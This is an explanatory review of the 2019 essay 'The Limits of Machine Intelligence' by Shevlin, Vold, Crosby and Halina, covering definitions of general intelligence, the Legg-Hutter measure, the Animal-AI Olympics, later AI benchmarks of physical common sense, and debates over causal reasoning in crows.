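# "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" (2019) by Shevlin, Vold, Crosby and Halina

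## The essay and its definition of general intelligence

*The limits of machine intelligence* is a five-page essay by Henry Shevlin, Karina Vold, Matthew Crosby and Marta Halina about how far artificial intelligence (AI) had come and what it still lacked. EMBO Reports, a journal for molecular biologists, published it online on 18 September 2019 in its "Science & Society" section. The authors define general intelligence, propose ways to measure it in machines, and consider whether existing methods could produce it. They report no new experiments.

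At the time, Shevlin, Vold and Halina worked at the University of Cambridge and Crosby at Imperial College London. All four had links to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to Huw Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The essay came out of its Kinds of Intelligence programme, which brings together research on machines, humans and other animals. The programme's ultimate aim, according to the centre's page *Kinds of intelligence*, is "mapping the space of possible intelligences". Halina led the programme in its early years. Shevlin's curriculum vitae (2026) lists him as its director from April 2023 to June 2026, and as a philosopher at Google DeepMind since May 2026. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the essay's main example of a machine without general intelligence.

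"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" argues that people and many animals can apply the same mental abilities to all sorts of tasks, and that the AI of 2019 could not. It holds that a machine could do so in principle, because animals are complex systems that already do, and nobody has given a good reason why machines could not be complex in the same way. To find out whether machines are getting closer, researchers need better tests than chess or image labelling, and Shevlin and colleagues look for them in research on animals, including their own contest, the Animal-AI Olympics. They leave open whether larger versions of existing methods will be enough, and expect the next decade to be crucial in settling the question. They also raise the possibility that humans who use machine learning to extend their own attention and planning may be part of the first "artificial" general intelligences.

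### AI as it looked in 2019

The essay's main examples are two game-playing machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Master beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. Deep Blue relied on hand-written rules and very fast search. AlphaGo learned to play using deep learning and reinforcement learning, the two techniques that dominated the field in 2019. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. These networks are made of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs improve. Reinforcement learning rewards actions that lead to a goal, so that the system chooses them more often. AlphaGo combined its networks with a search method that samples possible continuations of a game. It played millions of games against itself, but nothing it learned was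 useful outside Go.

"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" reports that more than 30 countries had announced AI research initiatives within three years. The European Commission had pledged to raise its investment to €1.5 billion by 2020, from €500 million in 2017, and China had committed $2.1 billion to a single technology park in Beijing. Shevlin and colleagues ask what all these investors took "intelligence" to mean.

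For a history of the field they borrow a scheme from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In the announcement of its "AI Next" campaign, DARPA (2018) divided AI into three waves:

- First-wave systems, from the 1960s on, follow handcrafted rules and handle narrowly defined tasks.
- Second-wave systems, from the 1990s on, find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. They adapt poorly when conditions change.
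- Third-wave systems, which did not yet exist, would recognise new situations and adapt to them.

"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" places Deep Blue in the first wave of AI and AlphaGo in the second. It also takes from DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* the hope that future machines would "function more as colleagues than as tools". The essay describes more than $2 billion of DARPA funding as going towards the third wave, but DARPA was spreading that sum over new and existing programmes, including some with routine aims such as faster vetting for security clearances.

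The essay does not discuss language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Seven months before it appeared, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had announced OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI trained this network only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and found that it could also do some reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising without training for any of those tasks. OpenAI called these abilities "rudimentary", so it is understandable that an essay for biologists would leave them out.

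Still, the omission matters for the argument. Shevlin and colleagues reject translation contests and the Winograd Schema (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) as measures of general intelligence, because the systems that did well on them typically used techniques that would not generalise to other problems. GPT-2 was a weak translator, but it did several different tasks using one network with one training goal.

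### From narrow to general intelligence

The essay starts its definitions with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for two months and ten men to pursue the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that had been described precisely enough. Shevlin and colleagues take from the proposal the definition that a machine counts as artificial intelligence if we would call a person intelligent for doing the same thing.

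This definition is too broad. Someone who plays superb chess can also learn a card game, follow an argument and find the way home, so when we call a chess player intelligent, we are relying on the fact that these abilities occur together in humans. Deep Blue played superb chess but lacked the other abilities. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" concludes that chess and Go never required general intelligence.

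"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" distinguishes narrow AI, which does well at specific tasks but cannot apply its abilities elsewhere, from general intelligence, the ability to use "the same core suite of cognitive resources on a wide range of different tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can. On this account, a human is more intelligent than AlphaGo because the human can apply their cognitive resources to vastly more tasks, regardless of speed or skill at arithmetic.

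If breadth is the criterion, animals count as intelligent too. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" cites the complex communication and social learning of bees, the long-distance navigation of migratory birds, and the memory and tool use of corvids (the crow family). It says all of this is rightly called intelligence because these animals reach their goals in varying environments and when facing different challenges.

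The corvids are a good example, but the migratory birds are doubtful. Navigating across a continent is impressive, but so is beating Ke Jie at Go, and a bird could in principle navigate with machinery that serves no other purpose. To count as general in the essay's sense, the bird would have to use the same resources for navigation as for feeding, nesting and dodging hawks. The essay gives no evidence that it does, and such evidence is hard to get. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same Cambridge centre, accepts that some animals show something like general intelligence, but warns that most studies have used few animals and a narrow range of tasks.

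### The Legg and Hutter measure

In support of their definition, Shevlin and colleagues quote a phrase from computer science: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The phrase comes from two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, and there it is only the informal version of an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

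The Greek letter π stands for the agent, which can be anything that takes in the history so far and chooses a next action. An environment, μ, such as a game of chess or a maze with food in it, receives those actions and sends back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The total is always between 0 and 1. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps the total reward within this range.

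K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter want this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that reasons this way will do well on average when simple environments count for more. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of all the weighted marks.

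A toy version with only three environments, of complexity 2, 3 and 4 bits, shows how the sum behaves:

| Agent | Mark at 2 bits (weight 0.25) | Mark at 3 bits (weight 0.125) | Mark at 4 bits (weight 0.0625) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.219 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

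The generalist never gets more than half marks but still scores three and a half times as much as the agent with a perfect record in the most complex environment. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, which scores very highly at chess and almost nothing elsewhere. Because chess is complex, it carries little weight, so they rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one.

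The last row fits the essay less well. An agent that can do only one thing outscores the generalist if that thing is simple enough. The full measure sums over infinitely many environments, so such an agent loses far more there than it does here. But the formula still rewards success in simple environments as well as breadth. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Shevlin and colleagues, by contrast, treat humans as the best existing example of general intelligence.

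Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. To find K for an environment, one would have to check whether any shorter program gives the same description. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. There are also infinitely many environments, and a tester can only try a finite sample. K also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable machine. But with environments as simple as those in the table, a two-bit shift would be enough to make the first and last swap places.

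Legg and Hutter acknowledge all this, and say they are offering a definition and leaving the practical test for later. They suggest replacing K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, arguing that the original definition is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly".

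### Three standards of generality

Shevlin and colleagues say that their idea of general intelligence "aligns well" with this definition. The two agree on breadth but differ on the agent's internal workings, on which Legg and Hutter place no limits. A collection of ten thousand narrow programs, with a switchboard that sends each problem to the right one, would have high universal intelligence if it scored well in enough environments. It would not be generally intelligent in the essay's sense, because its parts have no core resources in common.

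The switchboard also exposes a problem within the essay. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" measures machines against three different standards and moves between them without much comment. It defines AGI as the ability to solve almost all human tasks, and general intelligence as the flexible use of one set of resources. When it discusses how far AI has to go, it usually compares the versatility of machines with that of animals.

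The switchboard could, with enough programs, solve almost all human tasks without any flexible use of shared resources. A crow has the versatility (and, if the essay is right about corvids, the shared resources) but fails nearly every task that a human employer would set. A single network that could write, translate and program would use one set of resources very widely, but it might still be unable to cross a cluttered room that a rat crosses easily. There can therefore be three honest answers to whether AI has become "general", depending on which sense of the word is meant.

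Even the standard of human tasks is less definite than it looks, because no single human can do almost everything that humans do. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?* (2024) uses the name "scope challenge" for the opposite difficulty, which arises when a machine can do things that no human can. A system that translates between several hundred languages in seconds is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to general intelligence than a pocket calculator's speed, because although no person can match it, its ability is plainly an extension of something people do.

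None of this makes the essay's definition wrong. Chen (2026) notes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that researchers still have no widely agreed definition. He reviews six candidates before proposing his own, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind can only be more or less satisfactory for scientific work. Carnap found that people were using "probability" for two different things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. People may well be using "general intelligence" for different things too, with no broader concept that covers them all.

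Early in the essay, Shevlin and colleagues warn that the everyday notion of intelligence "may not pick out a single neatly defined cognitive capability". They also recall that twentieth-century eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress marginalised groups, so they have moral as well as scientific reasons to distrust a single ranking. But they go on to write about the "gap" between biological and artificial minds as though it could be measured on a single scale.

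Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later analysed the idea more systematically, separating capability from generality. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and define capability as the area under that curve. Generality depends on how closely the agent's successes are concentrated among the easiest tasks. An agent that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it has maximum generality, however low that level is. In their worked example, two agents have the same average score, 0.625. One does reliably well on easy problems and much worse on harder ones. The other solves only some of the problems at each level of difficulty and fails every problem from one of the four subject areas, so it counts as less general, even though its scores look more even from task to task.

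When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied this measure to real results, differences in generality did not match differences in capability. On a set of letter-series puzzles, a human had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. On another benchmark, simple reinforcement learning agents were about as capable as the human group and more general. That second result would be odd if "general" meant what it means in the essay, and it shows how much the measure depends on the choice of tasks and the scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty scale plays a prominent role. A researcher can base it on features of the problem, such as its size or the memory it requires, or on how many other agents fail it, and the same agent may look less general when the scale changes.

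## Tests of physical common sense taken from animal research

A measure of generality needs good tasks, but it is hard to find tasks that are fair to very different creatures. Shevlin and colleagues point out that psychologists can compare humans with one another because most have similar senses, limbs and kinds of memory. Animals vary far more, so an animal may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. The mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself, works only for species with reasonable eyesight. In a test of tool use, an octopus can grasp a stick with an arm, while a crow has to use its beak. An animal with poor self-control may know how to reach the food and still fail because it cannot stop itself from grabbing at it.

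This problem is worse for machines, which share no evolutionary history with us. Many of them, in the essay's words, "are not sensorimotor agents", meaning they have no senses and cannot move.

People now often describe what machines lack as "common sense" or "embodiment" (having a real or simulated body through which to sense and act). Shevlin and colleagues name neither as a gap, but their essay touches on both indirectly, through its remark about sensorimotor agents and the tests it recommends. These include tests of causal reasoning and of object permanence, which is knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The phrase "common sense" appears a year later in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), which describes the contest the essay had announced. Crosby and Halina worked on both the essay and the later paper. The contest was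 meant to test physical common sense in particular, the ability to perceive and predict how everyday objects behave and to act accordingly.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

The contest gave machines a simulated body and set them the kinds of tasks an animal would face. The arena is a small square room in a video game engine that simulates gravity, friction and collisions. It holds one agent and a few types of object, such as walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and coloured balls. The balls stand in for food. A green ball earns points and ends the round, and a yellow one earns points without ending it. The agent sees the room from its own position as a grid of coloured pixels. It can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right.

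Entrants could build any layouts in this arena and train their agents on them, but they could not see the Animal-AI Testbed, a set of 300 tasks with three variants each, or 900 configurations in all. They submitted their agents to a private server and learned only how many tests the agents had passed. Each test has a pass mark, usually high enough that an agent must collect all the food it can get within the time limit.

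The main point of the design was to keep the test tasks secret. Many AI benchmarks let a system practise on the test task or slight variations of it, and the system may then find a shortcut that works only on those tasks. For much the same reason, researchers who study animals often record only an animal's first encounter with a new apparatus.

In the detour task, experimenters put food behind a barrier, or inside a transparent cylinder whose open ends face away from the animal. In the cylinder version, the animal can see the food but has to move away from it to reach it. An agent that simply heads for anything food-coloured will push against the cylinder until time runs out. Crosby and colleagues wrote such an agent as a baseline. It passed 72.5% of the Y-mazes, where an animal chooses between two visible arms, but none of the detours. Passing a detour is therefore decent evidence of something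 more than attraction to food.

Failing one of these tests is harder to interpret. The agent may be unable to hold back, plan a route, or notice a transparent wall. To narrow this down, the Testbed includes 162 introductory configurations that present the arena's elements separately. If an agent cannot get up a ramp in an otherwise empty room, its failure on a harder task with a ramp is weak evidence about its reasoning.

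About 60 teams worked on the contest for four months in 2019, most of them with deep reinforcement learning. Their results on some of the 12 categories, as percentages of tests passed, were:

| Category | Hand-coded baseline | Best entrant | Mean of entrants that beat the baseline overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Radial mazes (remembering which arms one has visited) | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
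| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Spatial elimination (working out where food must be) | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

The Y-maze score is much less impressive when compared with the baseline. The object permanence score is strikingly low, given that chicks a few days old can keep track of a hidden object.

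The average entrant did worse than the baseline on tests of support and gravity. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that many failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the floor. The low scores are an example of the essay's measurement problem, because they do not by themselves show that the agents failed to understand falling objects.

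Crosby and colleagues also analysed generality, using a simpler method than the difficulty-based one that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later proposed. They compared each entrant's average score with the spread of its scores across categories. Of two agents with the same average, the one with the smaller spread counts as more general. Only the two best entrants, "Trrrrr" and "ironbar", counted as general by this measure. Their generality was modest, since even an imaginary agent that matched the best score in every category except the introductory one would have averaged about 44%.

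### Children in the same arena

It was unclear whether the tests were fair, because nobody had checked whether humans could pass them in this form. For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), researchers turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and gave it to children aged 6 to 10. The 52 children in the final sample earned an average of 61% of the available points, compared with 34% for 30 of the competition's AI agents. The two groups scored about the same on fetching food in the open and on simple choices between rewards, but the children did better on the game's other eight levels.

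The agents' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. When food lay behind a transparent block, both top agents drove into the block and kept pushing. "Trrrrr" could get around a fence to reach food inside a Y-shape, but did very poorly when it and the food swapped places. A child who can solve the first problem can generally solve the second.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The children had twice as long for each task, because adults in a pilot study could not solve several of the tasks within the agents' time limit. Unlike the agents, the children could also learn from one task to the next. They played at home without an experimenter, so parents or older siblings may have helped. But the agents received their own speed as numbers, while the children had to judge it from the screen.

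No age group of children did reliably better than the others, and experience with video games seemed to explain the children's scores better than age did. This is odd, because one would expect ten-year-olds to beat six-year-olds if these tasks measured only physical reasoning.

Tool use raises the same doubt. Both groups did badly at it, including on two tasks where the player must use a hook to drag food out of a forbidden zone. Human infants can solve a physical version of this problem, in which they pull a string, at about 42 weeks. But the game has no "pull" action, and the hook is so large that the player cannot see the whole scene. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible, but these difficulties make a low score on the hook tasks weak evidence that a child or machine doesn't understand hooks.

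Newer reinforcement learning did not improve much on these results. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its surroundings and had done very well in the game Minecraft. They let it practise on one variant of every task in the Testbed, which the original entrants could not do. It would still have placed only 25th in the 2019 contest, two places above a hand-coded agent. It trained for 25 million steps, compared with 70 million for "Trrrrr", and Voudouris and colleagues expect that more training and a better curriculum would help. No later run on all 900 configurations seems to have appeared. The tests have been public since 2020, so any new run will have to account for the possibility that they were in the model's training data.

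### Language models take the controls

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models that could also process images on the same 40 tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had any special training for the arena.

At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script using three commands. "Go" moved the agent a chosen distance, "Turn" rotated it by a chosen angle, and "Think" let the model reason in words before acting. The models passed some of the easiest tests and very few of the harder ones. Children did better on all the tests, and the models never beat the ten best agents from 2019. On the three easiest levels, showing the models a worked example first made no notable difference overall.

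The interface probably accounts for part of this. The model received no observations while a script was running, so if it turned the agent right around, it could miss food along the way. Objects in the arena also have momentum, so a command to go 35 units carries the agent across a 40-unit room. Mecattaf and colleagues describe many cases in which the model lined the agent up almost correctly, but the agent slid past the food and had to turn back. To save money, they also limited each attempt to 30 scripts, which hurt performance most when there was a lot of food to collect or the agent had to make fine adjustments. The children and the 2019 agents could adjust their course at every step and were limited only by time.

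These results show only that three models from 2024, with clumsy controls, were worse at this game than children. Nobody knows how a model from late 2026 would do with finer controls.

### Rodent tasks in text

More recently, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) have supported the essay's general strategy. In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, they argue that people who test language models should learn from the methods of animal research, and they apply those methods to transitive inference (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

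The benchmark *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026) tests language models on nine classic rodent experiments, rebuilt as grids of text characters with a symbol for each wall and an arrow for the animal. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It gets general advice about paying attention to rewards but is not told the goal, so it has to find out by trial and error, like a rat in an unfamiliar box.

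Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents. Three other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also outperformed the rodents. One test, the radial arm maze, has eight arms with food in four of them, and to do well the animal must remember where it has already been. Opus 4.7 scored 100% on this test, while the best openly downloadable model scored 10%. Bugaud takes this as a sign that larger scale and better training can close such gaps.

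Most of the frontier models did badly on avoidance learning, which looks like one of the simplest tasks. In a shuttle box, a rat learns to cross to the other compartment when a signal warns it of a coming shock. Most of the models succeeded only 10 to 40% of the time, against about 70% for rats. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scored 100%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models may be too cautious about acting early on, while the rewards are still unclear, and that each trial ends before they have learned enough.

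The headline comparison with rodents substantially overstates the models' performance. Bugaud ran each task with three views of the grid and counted only the best view for each task. The frontier models had just ten trials per task and view, so luck alone raises the best of the three scores. A model with a true success rate of 70% in every view would score about 82% on average by this method. Bugaud reports that using only the standard top-down view lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, around the rodent figure instead of clearly above it.

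The rodent figure is an estimate, because no rodent took these tests. Bugaud read approximate success rates off published learning curves, which used different measures and often came from animals that had already had several training sessions.

Some of the tasks also leave out what made the originals hard. In the real Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform, and must remember its location by landmarks. In the text version, the "hidden" platform appears on the map as a symbol, so a program that finds the symbol and walks to it succeeds every time. The grids also have no real physics, since nothing in them rolls, falls or blocks the view of something else. CheeseBench is a reasonable test of working memory and learning from reward, but a model could get full marks without any physical common sense.

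### Seeing, knowing and doing

Other recent benchmarks do show models physical scenes. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), models answered questions about basic mechanics using images. Accuracy ranged from 25%, roughly what guessing would give, to 85%. GPT-5 had the best overall scores on both balance and levers, at 70%.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, borrowed a test from child psychology. An experimenter pours water from one glass into another of a different shape, and the child has to say whether the amount is still the same. Luo and colleagues gave 112 models frames from videos of this kind and from matched videos in which the amount changed. Humans were right 98% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, and guessing would give 33%.

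In the matched videos, models that did well when the quantity stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed, because they were inclined to answer "the same" whatever happened. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, the models answered "the same" in 86% of the cases where that was the right answer. With the real frames, they got only about 60% of those cases right. This clean result shows the value of the controls that animal researchers insist on. But the best models in the study date from 2025, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for the models of late 2026.

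In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used pictures of block towers to test whether models need to handle objects to understand them, as many psychologists believe children do. They trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by letting it try moves and rewarding those that made stable towers. They trained another on examples of correct moves. Both became nearly perfect at centring a misplaced block on top of a tower, but neither could then centre a block that lay on the floor beside the tower, although the scenes looked alike. Trial and error had no clear advantage over learning from examples. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the embodiment idea, because the model was small and the "interaction" consisted of one move per picture.

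Robot control is the nearest thing in 2026 to the test that Shevlin and colleagues had in mind. In *WorldLeague*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated household tasks, such as finding a hidden object or turning a cutting board to fit into a narrow slot. A language model chooses where to grasp and how far to move, and a controller carries out the motion and reports back. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 of the 60. That score is low, but it comes from a general-purpose model, while the best agents of 2019 had trained for millions of steps in a single arena and could barely push a box to reach food.

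Zhou and colleagues also questioned the language models about each scene afterwards. In 72% of the episodes where a model answered everything correctly, it had made no measurable progress on the task. This is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because 32 of the 73 questions were about the scene at the start, and a robot that never moved could answer those. It is still a strong reason not to treat correct answers about objects as proof of physical common sense, which includes acting on what one knows.

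## Transfer, forgetting and learning from few examples

For machines that cannot move, and so cannot be tested in an arena, Shevlin and colleagues suggest measuring abstract traits: carrying information from one domain to another, retaining it over long periods, and correcting errors. They also suggest sorting animals and machines by the kinds of learning they can do. Many animals learn by association, as when a rat links a lever to food. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, learn by watching others of their species. A much smaller set, "perhaps limited to humans and birds", can use causal reasoning to work out how to do a task.

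Recording which kinds of learning a system can do would give it an "intelligence profile" with several dimensions. This is an attractive alternative to a single score, but only if researchers can tell the kinds of learning apart, and the essay's own example of causal reasoning shows how hard that is.

### Crows and water tubes

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises to within reach. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, turned the story into the experiment that the essay cites. They caught six wild New Caledonian crows, a species that makes its own tools, and trained them to drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform. Then they gave the birds tubes of water with a piece of meat floating just out of reach. Each task offered a choice between two tubes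 or two kinds of object, over 20 trials:

| Choice | Better option | Choices of the better option (%) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | Water | 76.3 | 6 |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | 88.0 | 6 |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | 89.0 | 5 |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | Narrow | 39.3 | 5 |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | Wide | 86.8 | 4 |
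| Two outer tubes, one secretly connected to the baited tube | Connected | 48.9 | 4 |

The 39.3% is below chance only because a bird that started on the wide tube needed about seven objects to reach the meat, compared with two for the narrow one. On the first drop of each trial, the birds chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which is no better than chance with so few trials.

In the last task, the U-tube, the meat floats in a central tube too narrow for stones, and a hidden pipe joins that tube to one of its neighbours. A bird that repeats whatever brings the meat closer should solve it, but the crows failed. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows expected a stone to raise the water only in the tube where it fell, which would make the failure itself a sign of causal understanding. This argument is delicate, and they also offer more mundane explanations, such as that a bird at one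 tube cannot easily watch another.

Shevlin and colleagues rate the crows' abilities as similar to those of children aged five to seven. The comparison is loose because children usually get three to five trials, while birds get 15 to 20 (*Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*, 2018).

### The case for trial and error

Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, pooled results from 28 birds in five articles. They counted each dropped object as a chance to learn, whereas earlier researchers had counted each trial. The birds had no reliable preference for water over sand at the start, but their odds of choosing water rose by about 4% with each drop.

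After dropping a stone into water, a bird had five-to-one odds of choosing water again, but after dropping one into sand, it had no reliable preference. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that the birds learned from their successes but not from their failures, which would be surprising in an animal that understood why sand doesn't work. The birds also didn't learn later tasks reliably faster than earlier ones. Hennefield and colleagues think that experiments like this cannot separate causal reasoning from trial and error.

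Solid objects are an exception, because the crows strongly preferred them from the first drop. But the birds had practised with stones, so they may just have picked whatever looked most like a stone. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* (2016) found such biases in crows but not in children.

The meta-analysis also has weaknesses. A bird that kept choosing the tube it used last would show much the same pattern of repeated choices without learning from either outcome. And the evidence against transfer is a null result. When Hennefield and colleagues left out the tasks that most birds never learned, the effect of task order narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

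Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, reported the first animal to solve the U-tube task. By Hennefield and colleagues' count, one crow in five solved it. None of five crows solved a version in which the connecting pipe was visible, so it is unlikely that the successful bird understood how the tubes were connected.

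In *Folk Physics for Crows?* (2020), Taylor, a member of the original crow team, reviews experiments in which a crow must pull food out of a tube without dropping it into a hole. Three of six crows learned to do this, and then avoided a hole in a table that looked quite different from the tube. But they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a bottom that would trap the food. Taylor finds no evidence so far that crows reason about unobservable causes such as gravity, but thinks it is too early to rule this out, because small changes in a task can greatly change an animal's results.

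In *Towards ending the animal cognition war*, Starzak and Gray (2021) reject the choice between association and causal understanding. They argue that critics can invent an associative explanation for any result after the fact, so the availability of one proves little. They would instead ask where an animal gets its causal information, how well it combines different pieces of that information, and how explicitly it represents them.

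Marta Halina, who co-wrote the essay, went further in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022). She considers a powerful form of association in which an animal can link new combinations of things, even when they are separated in time, and build on what it has already learned. A rook that spends its youth handling objects would learn that solid things do not pass through each other, and could apply this to apparatus it had never seen. Halina argues that this could explain even the success of Guillem, the only one of seven rooks to pass all four versions of a tube test. She proposes that researchers stop treating association as the default explanation, and test for animals' characteristic errors, biases and limits instead of for whether they solve the problem. If she is right about rooks, the essay's line between associative and causal learners is much less clear than it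 looked in 2019.

### Are humans and birds the only causal reasoners?

The essay's "humans and birds" is doubtful on any consistent standard. If causal reasoning means thinking about hidden forces, there is no good evidence that crows do it. If it means using real causal links more readily than arbitrary ones, several mammals seem to qualify:

- Great apes found food from the rattle of a shaken cup, but not when an experimenter played a recording of the rattle over it, according to a review of earlier work by Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*.
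- Capuchin monkeys in *What happened?* (2021) learned to find a reward from physical traces, but stayed at chance with arbitrary signs.
- Rats can pick up causal information by watching events unfold, according to an experiment that Starzak and Gray cite.

There are negative results too. Civelek and colleagues dropped a ball down an opaque forked tube and played a "ding" or a "clack" to indicate which cup it landed in. Four-year-olds did better when the sound came after the drop, when the ball could have caused it, than when it came before. Eleven chimpanzees performed at chance in both cases, though they may simply find sounds hard to tell apart.

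Crows also make it doubtful that the kinds of learning form a ladder. They are among the best animals at solving physical problems, but Starzak and Gray report that they show no ability to imitate one another. A dog might beat them at imitation, supposedly the easier kind of learning. This supports the essay's idea of a profile, since a single ranking would hide such differences.

### Inferring a profile from test results

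*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to calculate capability profiles for machines. Suppose an agent fails to find food behind a wall. It may have forgotten the food, lost track of where it was, or been unable to steer around the wall. If it passes other tests that need memory and steering, the most likely explanation is that it does not realise hidden food still exists.

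Burden and colleagues first describe what each task demands, then infer the abilities that would best explain an agent's successes and failures. They tried this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI contest with 69 simple tasks. Each agent's profile had four parts: navigation, vision, a preference for left or right, and unexplained noise. An agent's navigation performance depends on how far its ability exceeds the demands of the task, such as the distance to the food. Its visual performance depends in the same way on the size of the food. The model multiplies the two because steering well doesn't help an agent that cannot see the food.

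A hypothetical agent that scores 0.9 for navigation and 0.2 for vision on a task should succeed about 18% of the time, and so should one with the scores reversed. To tell them apart, a tester needs some tasks with large, distant food and others with small food nearby. Burden and colleagues found entrants in the middle of the table with noticeably different strengths.

This method is more precise than the essay's profiles, but it measures abilities such as navigation and vision, which are not kinds of learning. It can also find only the abilities that the researchers put into the model. If they leave out memory, a forgetful agent will look like a noisy one.

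### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and transfer

The essay uses AlphaGo as its example of a system without transfer. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also lacked transfer, although it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so each network was as narrow as AlphaGo, and nothing the chess network learned helped another to play Go. A person who takes up Go after chess can still play chess, and probably starts with some useful habits, such as looking a few moves ahead.

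Researchers can measure transfer by comparing a system that has already learned something else with one that starts fresh. If the fresh system needs 1,000 games to reach some standard and the experienced one needs 600, earlier learning has helped. If the experienced one needs 1,300, earlier learning has slowed it down. AlphaZero, by design, gets no benefit from earlier learning. Hennefield and colleagues found no reliable benefit in their birds either, although the crows that moved from tube to table did transfer something. Shevlin and colleagues write that the AI of 2019 did "not come close to biological entities on any of these metrics", but the animals' own scores are uncertain.

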